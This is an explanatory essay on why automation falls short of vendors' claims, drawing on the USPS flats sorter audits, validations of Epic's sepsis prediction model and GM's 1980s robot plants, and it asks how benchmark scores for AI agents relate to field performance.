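# Why shop-floor automation so often underperformed its vendors' claims, and what this means for testing AI agents

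## What was promised, what was delivered, and how each is measured

In December 2006 the United States Postal Service approved the purchase of 100 machines to sort large envelopes, catalogues and magazines, assuming each would handle 16,500 pieces an hour. *Flats Sequencing System* (2010), an audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, reported that the machines in use in May 2010 averaged 9,958 pieces an hour.

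The mail sorter is an example of shop-floor automation, meaning machinery and software that take over physical or clerical work in a factory, warehouse, hospital or mail depot. Buyers usually commit their money before they have seen such a system do their own work, so they rely on a figure from the seller, the developer or the project's sponsor inside the buying organisation. That figure is the claimed performance. Field performance is what the system achieves in ordinary use at a customer's site. The shortfall is claimed performance minus field performance, in the same unit. For the mail sorter it was 6,542 pieces an hour, or about 40% of the claim.

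Performance has to be measured against the claim as it stood when the buyer decided. *Flats Sequencing System Performance* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2018) recounts that mail volume fell steeply after 2008 and that postal managers cut the hourly goal to 11,500 in 2010. The hourly rate of 9,958 misses the new goal by only 13%, but the Postal Service had spent its money on the basis of the old goal.

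### Speed, uptime, accuracy, labour and profit

A vendor makes several promises in a single sale, and the machine can meet some but not others. Throughput is the number of good units that a whole system finishes per hour. Availability is the share of planned running time in which a machine can work. The sorter's contract set figures for both, as well as for accuracy, damage and the share of mail the machine accepted.

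The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Flats Sequencing System* (2009) reports that in a spring 2009 test, the machine put 98.4% of pieces in the right order, close to the required 98.7%. Availability was 64.75%, against a required 95%, and the machine damaged mail at more than twice the permitted rate. In the first test, in late 2008, availability had come out at minus 16%, because the logged repair time exceeded the machine's logged running time.

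Whether a machine meets its speed requirement can depend on how the contract defines speed. In the same 2009 test, the sorter ran at 12,603 pieces an hour, short of the required 16,500. But the contract had a second speed requirement that counted only delivery zones with more than 15,000 pieces, and the machine passed that one on the same days with the same mail, reaching 15,566 against a required 14,500. Both measures excluded stoppages for which the supplier was not responsible, so even the lower figure was higher than the output a depot manager would see per hour of elapsed time.

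Labour savings are a separate promise. The 2018 audit covered 18 of the sorters, in a region that included Maryland, Virginia and Georgia. Their daily volume was 46% below the already reduced goal and their running time was 27% below its goal, yet they sorted 1% more pieces per hour of staff time than planned. Labour savings can also fall short. FreightWaves' *Automation underperforming for US Postal Service, watchdog says* reports that the Postal Service deployed 350 driverless vehicles between 2019 and 2022, and that its auditors estimated a $105 million shortfall in labour savings because the depots severely underused them.

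Profit is the promise that matters most to the buyer, and a small shortfall in another promise can greatly reduce it. Early in 2010 postal managers forecast a gain of at least $872 million from the sorters, assuming they would process 12,500 pieces an hour. (The gain is a net present value, meaning future gains and costs added up in today's money.) The USPS Office of Inspector General reran the same cash-flow model with 10,315 pieces an hour, the rate achieved by the machine with the most operating experience. It kept the running hours and accept rate almost the same and got $215 million. Throughput about 17% lower removed three quarters of the gain, since the purchase price is the same even if a machine runs slowly. The forecast also included savings from cutting temporary letter carriers, many of them in districts that would never have a sorter. Without those savings, the model showed a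 loss of $311 million.

The Postal Service disputed this. Its managers expected the machines to improve over a ten-year life, and said that the auditors had ignored savings on floor space and vehicles. It later told a court that each sorter saved about $325,408 a month compared with sorting by hand, according to PIworld's *FSS Is Saving Big Bucks, USPS Claims*. For 100 machines, that is roughly $390 million a year, about a third below the $599.5 million in the original plan. The Postal Service had reason to give a high figure, because in that lawsuit it was claiming lost savings from the maker. In 2018, the USPS Office of Inspector General found that a piece cost about six cents on the new sorters and two cents on the older machines, before counting any time saved for letter carriers. It also found that the Postal Service had no current study of what the sorters saved. It is unsettled whether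 the sorters paid for themselves despite being slow.

### Maker, integrator, buyer and sponsor

An industrial robot arm needs a gripper or welding torch, conveyors, worktables, sensors, guards and a program to do useful work. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, therefore distinguishes the robot manufacturer from the robot integrator, the firm responsible for combining the robot and its surrounding equipment for a particular application. Some manufacturers and some buyers do this work themselves. This division means a manufacturer can rate an arm honestly without knowing how fast the finished line will run.

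The buyer supplies the work to be done, the building, the staff and often the maintenance. The buyer also usually has an internal sponsor, a manager or department that argues for the purchase and produces the forecast the board votes on. If the sponsor is too optimistic, results can fall short of the forecast even when the vendor has not exaggerated.

The mail sorter shows how hard it can be to apportion blame. Northrop Grumman both made and integrated the machine. Its dispute with the Postal Service went to trial, and the judge's opinion, *Northrop Grumman Systems Corporation v. USA* (Bruggink, 2022), found fault on both sides. The two had signed a fixed-price contract for $874 million in February 2007, six months before the pre-production machine's first factory test. Northrop's own engineering manager estimated that a quarter of the design was still unfinished. Up to 100 postal representatives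 gave the company's engineers their opinions and preferences, and nobody coordinated them. The judge rejected both parties' main claims for delay. Northrop got its unpaid contract balance, about $67 million plus interest according to FedScoop's *Federal judge denies USPS request to reconsider $67M award*, and the Postal Service got some smaller sums, including the cost of one repeated test.

Northrop did not cause the fall in mail either. The purchase plan assumed 280,500 pieces a day for each machine, and the early machines averaged 127,100. Misjudged demand is common in heavy industry too. *Closing the Operational Performance Gap*, by IPA, a consultancy that studies large capital projects, examined plants that made less than 80% of their intended output in their first year for reasons outside the plant. In about half of these cases, the company had misjudged its market. That figure covers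 only plants held back by outside causes, so it is not the share of all disappointing plants whose companies misjudged demand. From its wider data, IPA concludes that business decisions affect early operation more often than technical faults do, though it also sells advice on such decisions.

### What a test before purchase can show

An acceptance test is a test, agreed in the contract, that a system must pass before the buyer accepts it. Under the sorter's contract, the machines had to pass each of three stages before moving to the next: a factory test without live mail, a test of the first production machine at a depot in Dulles, Virginia, and a separate test of every machine at its own site.

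An acceptance test protects a buyer only if the buyer is willing to reject a machine that fails. The Postal Service and its supplier skipped the factory test of the first production machine. That machine failed its test at Dulles in 2008 and again in 2009, but the Postal Service kept installing others, partly to collect the savings sooner. It had already been lenient with the pre-production machine, which also fell short of 16,500 pieces an hour. It accepted $500,000 in compensation for that shortfall, and the USPS Office of Inspector General, in *Management of Contract Changes*, found no documented basis for the amount.

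A properly conducted test can also mislead. In April 2010 engineers tested upgrades to the Dulles machine under controlled conditions, with the programme's managers choosing the type of mail, the operating environment and the maintenance support. A month later the auditors had figures for the same upgraded machine in daily use.

| Measure | Required or planned | Dulles, controlled test, April 2010 | Dulles, in use, May 2010 | All sites, in use, May 2010 |
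|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (pieces an hour) | 16,500 | 14,181 | 10,315 | 9,958 |
| Share of mail accepted | 94.6% | 94.66% | 94.0% | 92.08% |
| Availability | 95% | 82.85% | no figure | no figure |
| Running hours a day | 17 | no figure | 17.1 | 12.8 |

The machine at Dulles fell 6,185 pieces an hour short of the requirement. The controlled test had shown a shortfall of 2,319, and the other 3,866 appeared only in ordinary use, at the same site and within weeks of the test.

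Dulles was also the best case, with the longest experience and the supplier's technicians on hand. The USPS Office of Inspector General had therefore advised the Postal Service in 2009 to install just one more machine, at a different site, and wait until it passed. The equivalent precaution in medicine and statistics is external validation, which means testing a system on sites and data its developer did not use, to guard against one that works well only where its makers have tuned it.

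### Rated speed and overall equipment effectiveness

The design capacity, or nameplate capacity, of a plant or machine is the output its engineers built it to produce. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND study of chemical, oil and mineral plants, reports that planners usually assume a plant will produce 85 to 95% of its design capacity, leaving the rest for maintenance. Design capacity is also an imperfect measure, because some firms oversize equipment to be sure of meeting their goals or to leave room for growth.

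For single machines the usual measure is overall equipment effectiveness, the product of three fractions:

overall equipment effectiveness = availability × (actual speed ÷ rated speed) × share of good units

Suppose a machine is rated at 1,000 units an hour. It runs for 90% of its planned time, short jams and cautious settings hold it to 85% of its rated speed, and 95% of what it makes is good. The owner gets about 730 good units per planned hour (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73). A buyer who took the rated speed as a forecast of output would get about 27% less than expected, even though nothing major had gone wrong.

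Real factories often do worse. *Handling of production disturbances in the manufacturing industry* cites an average OEE of 51.5% across more than 90 Swedish companies between 2006 and 2012, and earlier studies with averages between 40 and 60%. *Identification of maintenance improvement potential using OEE assessment* (Ylipää, Skoogh and colleagues, 2017) analysed the Swedish data and found that losses of operational efficiency were the largest, followed by losses of availability. These averages show how much less a factory normally produces in a day than its machines' rated speed would allow, but they are not shortfalls in the sense used here, because nobody compared them with the vendors' claims.

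The mail sorters' daily output can be calculated the same way. They ran at 60% of the planned speed for 75% of the planned hours, which gives 45% of the planned daily volume (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45), and the auditors counted the same proportion. But the shortfall can't be divided neatly between maker and buyer, because a shortage of mail reduces running hours and may also reduce speed. In the 2009 test, the machines ran faster in large delivery zones, which suggests that some of the lost speed may be due to low mail volume.

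Overall equipment effectiveness reaches 100% when a machine makes only flawless items at the ideal speed throughout its scheduled hours, and it omits losses that no repair or rearrangement of the equipment would fix, as *An Adaptive Learning Approach to Multivariate Time Forecasting in Industrial Processes* (2024) explains. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026) notes that the measure also leaves out queues and the machine's effect on everything around it. A machine can therefore score well while half-finished work piles up behind it. Measuring throughput at the end of the whole system reveals this problem.

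### The same question for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. It might search a company's records, write and run a program, or process a refund. Developers and buyers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Like a rated speed, a benchmark score can be accurate and repeatable, yet still describe performance on preselected tasks under arranged conditions, much as the postal managers chose the mail for their test. What accounts for the difference between that score and field performance? And which tests have better predictive validity, meaning that their scores forecast field performance more closely?

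Old automation can help answer this because people have had decades to measure it, but the best-documented cases are a selected sample. The General Motors car plants of the 1980s became famous because they went badly, and the mail sorter's hourly rates are public because government auditors followed the programme and the machine's maker went to court. Such cases can show how shortfalls arise, but not how often. The Postal Service also bought package sorters. According to Postal Times's summary of the USPS Office of Inspector General's *The Single Induction Package Sorter Machine Deployment and Performance* (2023), these met their goal for pieces per hour on a national average and were on track to earn their planned return, though 33 facilities missed the hourly goal and 21 of the machines were underused.

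## Test scores that measured something other than the job: sepsis alarms in hospitals

Postal auditors could judge a sorting machine by counting envelopes, but a hospital alarm is harder to judge because someone first has to decide which alarms count as correct and how early an alarm must come to be useful.

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but doctors often can't tell when a patient is developing sepsis. Epic Systems sells the records software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses each patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get a warning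 when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The curve plots correct alarms against false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 20 and 5, and three without it score 8, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

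The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. It doesn't change with the hospital's alarm threshold or with how common sepsis is, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But the share of alarms that are correct depends on both, so a nurse can't learn it from the AUROC.

### The 2021 test in Michigan

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, which is 0.13 to 0.20 lower than claimed. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was between two fifths and half of what was claimed.

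The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm, which was within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold the model raised an alarm in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis (67%). It caught the other 843, so its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, was about 12% (843 ÷ 6,971). Even if staff responded only to the first alarm for each patient, they would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

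### Alarms that came after the doctor had acted

In the University of Michigan account, Singh said that Epic had not miscalculated and attributed the difference to how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Epic's developers had identified cases from hospital bills, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. They had dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model also used antibiotics as one of its inputs.

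Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at nine in the morning and orders antibiotics. At a quarter past nine the model recalculates, and the new order pushes the patient's score over the alarm threshold. At noon, test results show failing organs and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. If any alarm before noon counts as a success, this one is scored as a warning nearly three hours ahead, even though the doctor had begun treatment before it went off. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the model's input data already contain traces of the answer, in this case the doctor's suspicion.

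Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis patients caught | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
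| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and a blood test for lactate. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. When only predictions made before any such order were counted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of its alarms were correct, and 4.9% of all hospitalisations involved sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

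Part of this drop occurs because any model has less information early in a hospital stay. To allow for that, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from clinicians. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Predicting sepsis before a doctor suspects it is therefore hard for any model, but Epic's model also relied on doctors' actions. Researchers at another health system found the same pattern in its records from 2019 and 2020. They wrote that the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had recognised it and acted, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*.

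Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement to Jercich (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before switching the model on. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

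A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than 67% of the sepsis patients, and its AUROC would not have changed, because AUROC covers every threshold. A better argument for the model is the 183 sepsis patients it flagged who did not get antibiotics in time. They were 7% of all the sepsis patients, and staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much time and money a response takes and how often it saves a life, and an accuracy study can't measure either.

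### A better model that is still usually wrong when it sounds

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition under which a patient has sepsis when organ function worsens by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. Epic also replaced the original formula with many decision trees and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients' data.

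Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Wong and Singh were again among the researchers. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 at the four sites, and the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers excluded predictions made after a clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new version still scored 0.80 to 0.90. By this measure, Epic had largely fixed the leakage and eliminated the shortfall from its reported results.

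Even so, between 74% and 87% of the alarms were false when the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis patients. The reason is that few patients have sepsis. In Michigan the figure was 4.1% of the visits in the analysis, so 10,000 visits would include 410 with sepsis and 9,590 without. The model catches 60% of the 410, which is 246. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it correctly stays silent, is 83%. It therefore raises a false alarm for the other 17% of the 9,590, or about 1,630 people. That makes 1,876 alarms, of which 246 are correct, or 13%. In general:

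positive predictive value = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

For at least half of the alarms in Michigan to be correct, the model could raise no more than 246 false alarms per 10,000 visits. That would require raising its specificity from 83% to more than 97% without lowering its sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients it catches.

| At the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis patients | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
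|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alarms correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUROC of the four hospitals, but a smaller share of its alarms was correct than at Oregon Health & Science University, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A buyer who compared the two hospitals by AUROC would wrongly expect MetroHealth's alarms to be correct more often.

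Epic can't fairly be blamed for this, because the second version performs roughly as it did in Epic's own tests. In those tests, 14 to 20% of alarms were correct at the same 60% sensitivity, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The risk is that a hospital executive sees an AUROC of 0.86 and assumes that 86% of alarms will be right.

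The figures for the new version also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count. Epic advises against using scores from that hour without a blood count because they vary too much. In Michigan these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remainder, it warns staff ahead of time in about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70). No alarm could have given much notice of sepsis that began within an hour of arrival, but a hospital has to plan to treat those patients too.

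Sepsis-3 may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In the survey behind *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7.0 hours before onset under Sepsis-3. In the four-site study, the typical correct alarm came 7.3 hours before onset in Michigan and 10.3 hours in Oregon, but only 4.2 hours at MetroHealth and 1.9 at Emory. The survey used only eight written cases, and clinicians reading a case at leisure may notice more than they would on a busy ward. Still, an alarm can come before onset under Sepsis-3 but after a clinician would have started antibiotics. Sepsis-3 also requires that staff took cultures and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case, and an alarm for that patient doesn't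 count as correct.

### Scoring each patient or each prediction

All the AUROCs so far were calculated by patient, counting each patient once. The second version produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median Michigan patient had 93 scores. To get one score per patient, researchers keep only the highest before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. They can instead calculate the AUROC by prediction, keeping every score and checking whether sepsis followed it within a set time, such as eight hours.

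*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, where the new version was running without showing its scores to staff. For patients with sepsis, the patient method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset. The prediction method used the highest score of the previous two hours, taken every hour from two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

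The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when scored by patient and 0.62 when scored by prediction. Scoring by prediction also lowered the share of alarms that were correct from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alarms for each correct one instead of six.

Tuttle and colleagues give several reasons why the patient method overstated the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, the method looked only at the last eight hours before onset, so a false alarm on Monday wasn't counted if sepsis began on Thursday. Choosing those eight hours also requires knowing when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows. The model also had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, whose median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

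They also tried muting the alarm for eight hours after it sounded, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alarms. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. An early false alarm could silence a later, correct one that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital's settings can therefore undo much of a model's accuracy, and a developer's test would not show this unless it included those settings.

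The drop at Tufts is unusually large. At the four sites of the larger study, scoring by prediction over 12 hours gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, which were 0.04 to 0.07 lower than scoring by patient. Dutta and colleagues found a fall from 0.89 to 0.84 with an eight-hour window when they tested the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Tufts used the general version of the model, without retraining it on local patients. Its researchers also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so the model had to rank patients who had been in hospital equally long. This is harder than ranking everyone together, and it may explain part of the difference.

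The patient method can also make a model look worse. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a different model to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis often had longer records, because the records of patients with sepsis stopped at onset. A longer record made a high score by chance more likely. When they matched the two groups for record length, the AUROC by patient rose by 0.08.

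The right scoring method depends on how the hospital uses the alarm. If an alarm puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital mainly needs to know whether it flagged the right people, and scoring by patient roughly measures that. If every alarm interrupts a nurse, the hospital needs to know how many interruptions to expect. In the four-site study, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only four to eight if sepsis at any time during the stay counted.

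### The same model in different hospitals

A figure from one hospital may not hold at the next, even if it measures the right outcome and is scored sensibly. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University studied the first version at nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments at a threshold of 6, as in the 2021 study. The alarm sounded in 4.9% of visits there, against 18% of hospitalisations in Michigan, and caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

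The second version also varies between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's. The researchers could pick the right threshold only because they already knew which patients had developed sepsis, so a hospital has to identify the sepsis cases in its own records before it can choose one.

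Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops on the ward. The Michigan and Oregon data came from specialist centres with complicated patients, where fewer than half of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with most cases at Emory and MetroHealth.

The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the 198,494 visits were by people who went home from the emergency department without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a failing kidney. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. A developer can therefore report a higher figure for the same model by including more healthy people in the test, without misreporting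 anything.

The AUROC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. To check for leakage, they also limited which predictions counted. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC held up when they counted only predictions before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those before the first lactate test. The four-site study found much smaller drops when it used lactate orders as the cut-off, so whether the new version avoids leakage may depend on the hospital and on which order comes first there.

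### Whether patients did better

Hospitals buy sepsis alarms to save lives, but a model could rank patients perfectly by risk without saving any if staff ignored it or already knew who was at risk. In 2021 Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A later before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis once the alarm was in use, but Dutta and colleagues consider that study open to serious bias. It identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

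A randomised trial avoids that problem. MetroHealth ran one in its emergency department with Epic's model and published it in early 2022, before the second version came out. Doctors and pharmacists saw the alarm for one group of patients but not for the other. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, reports that among the 598 patients with sepsis, the median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alarm group and 3.0 hours in the other. In the 28 days after arrival, patients in the alarm group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

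The version that did badly in Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. Unlike the Michigan study, the Cleveland trial took place in an emergency department, where these models tend to do best. MetroHealth had also arranged for a pharmacist to act on each alarm, and the trial can't separate the alarm's effect from the pharmacist's. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, told MetroHealth that studies of the score in isolation did not reflect how hospitals would use it.

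Other results are less encouraging. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which Epic's first version did not shorten the time to antibiotics. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes a randomised test of another developer's septic shock alert. Staff treated 39.0% of patients early when they had the alert and 38.9% when they did not. The alert also had no material effect on the time to antibiotics or on how many patients went into shock.

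By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. Neither of the two large 2026 validations measured deaths or treatment times under the second version. There is good evidence that it ranks patients better than the first, but the randomised evidence of benefit comes from the first version, at one hospital with a pharmacist on call.

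## Untried steps in a linked line: car plants and first-of-a-kind process plants

A sepsis model is a single program, and much of its shortfall came from how its developer measured it. A production line can fall short even when every machine's maker has measured honestly, because each station depends on the ones before and after it.

Suppose a line has 20 stations, each with an availability of 98%, and no room to store work between them. When one station stops, the others soon have nothing to work on or nowhere to put what they have finished. If the stations break down independently, all 20 are working at the same moment only about two thirds of the time:

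line availability = 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

This formula assumes that a station is as likely to break down when the line is stopped as when it is running. Jams and broken tools mostly happen while a machine is running, so the line does slightly better than the formula predicts. For every 100 hours the line runs, each station needs about two hours of repair, and the 20 stations need about 41 hours in total. The line therefore runs for 100 hours out of every 141, or 71% of the time. By either calculation, a buyer who expected 98% loses more than a quarter of the expected output, even though every supplier has kept its promise. To get 95% from the line under the first formula, the buyer would need stations that each work 99.7% of the time.

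The usual remedy is a buffer, a store of half-finished work between two stations. If a station on one side breaks down, the stations on the other side can keep working until the store runs out or fills up. One very large buffer in the middle turns the line into two lines of ten stations. Each of these is available 82% of the time (0.98^10), and the output of the whole line approaches 82% of its maximum.

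| Large buffers | Stations in each section | Upper limit on line availability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 82% |
| 3 | 5 | 90% |
| 19 | 1 | 98% |

Real buffers achieve less. On a line that makes 60 cars an hour, a store of 30 car bodies covers a stop of half an hour, but a software fault that takes an afternoon to find will empty it. Buffers also take up floor space and tie up money, and defects can go unnoticed while the pieces sit in the store. To size a buffer, designers therefore have to guess how long stops will last, which is hardest for machines that nobody has yet run in production.

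### General Motors in the 1980s

In 1979 a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to make than a similar American one, according to a University of Texas account of General Motors' automation programme. Many American executives attributed this difference to wages. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, planned to close the gap by replacing workers with robots. *GM Centennial* (Weber, 2008) reports that the company had 302 robots in 1980 and aimed to have 14,000 by the end of the decade.

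GM's showcase was the Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 to build Cadillacs, Buicks and Oldsmobiles. The University of Texas' *GM's Plants* puts its cost at $500 million and lists 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that move car bodies and parts. Weber counts 2,000 programmable devices in all, so the robots were a small part of the new equipment. At the opening, the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985) reported that the plant would eventually employ 4,500 workers and build 60 cars an hour.

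A year after it opened, the plant was running at half its capacity, according to the University of Texas' *Results*, which relies on a 1991 magazine article. If capacity meant the 60 cars an hour announced at the opening, the shortfall was about 30 cars an hour. This estimate combines two sources because nobody seems to have published the plant's actual hourly rate.

Some robots smashed into the cars or took each other apart, and others sprayed paint everywhere or fitted the wrong equipment. The guided vehicles often broke down. The monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so the robots went without adjustments they needed. According to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*, the car industry analyst Maryann Keller saw technicians there stop lines for hours while they hunted for software faults, and computers send wrong instructions that put body parts on the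 wrong cars. The long stops probably cost more than the famous incidents of robots painting each other, since a two-hour stop at 60 cars an hour loses 120 cars.

The plant also needed more workers than GM had forecast. In 1986 it employed more than 5,900 people on two shifts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM May Spend $1 Billion to Shift Output* (1989). That was about 30% more than the 4,500 announced, though the two counts may not cover quite the same staff. The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* (November 1986) likewise reported that two of GM's newest plants, one of them in Detroit, employed substantially more people and were less productive than many older factories run by American rivals. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several Detroit car makers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*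 that GM removed assembly workers but then needed technicians and other support staff, who were much more expensive.

Weak demand could also explain the low output. By December 1989 the plant had been operating well below capacity for several years, and it had fewer than 3,600 workers on a single shift because its luxury cars were selling slowly. But weak demand explains the later years better than 1986, when GM was still staffing two shifts. A company doesn't usually do that when it already has enough cars to sell. The technical faults therefore probably explain much of the early shortfall, though no source gives the share due to each cause.

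### Too many new things at once

Susumu Uchikawa, an adviser from Toyota, had warned GM that it was overloading Hamtramck with untested automation and a new workforce at the same time, according to Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016). Plant manager Larry Tibbitts later told IndustryWeek that simply removing the unproved and misapplied technology had improved production. The robots themselves were not the problem, since by 2001 the plant had more than 1,100 of them, over four times as many as at its opening, and Automotive Design & Production reported that it led the rankings of efficient luxury-car plants.

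Another GM plant, Buick City in Flint, Michigan, did worse at first. GM had gutted an old factory, installed more than 200 robots and cut the stock of parts to about four hours' worth, compared with five days' worth at other American plants. Production started in September 1985. The Christian Science Monitor's *Buick Sets Pace for General Motors* reports that in the first three months the line averaged 10 cars an hour against a capacity of 74, a shortfall of 86%. Any new car plant starts slowly, so this figure is not directly comparable with Hamtramck's after a year. But a plant with four hours of parts has little protection against a late delivery, and Buick City was trying out low stocks, the robots and a new car at once. It later became one of GM's best plants.

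GM's engineers knew that linked lines were fragile. For the family cars planned for 1987, known internally as the GM10s, they proposed replacing the moving line with guided vehicles that would carry each car between independent work cells. A car with a fault could wait in its cell or go to a repair bay without holding up the others. This would have made the stations much less dependent on each other, but the guided vehicles and control software still didn't work properly. With the launch at risk, GM went back to an ordinary assembly line, which a senior GM source described to The Christian Science Monitor as "the most recent production method that worked".

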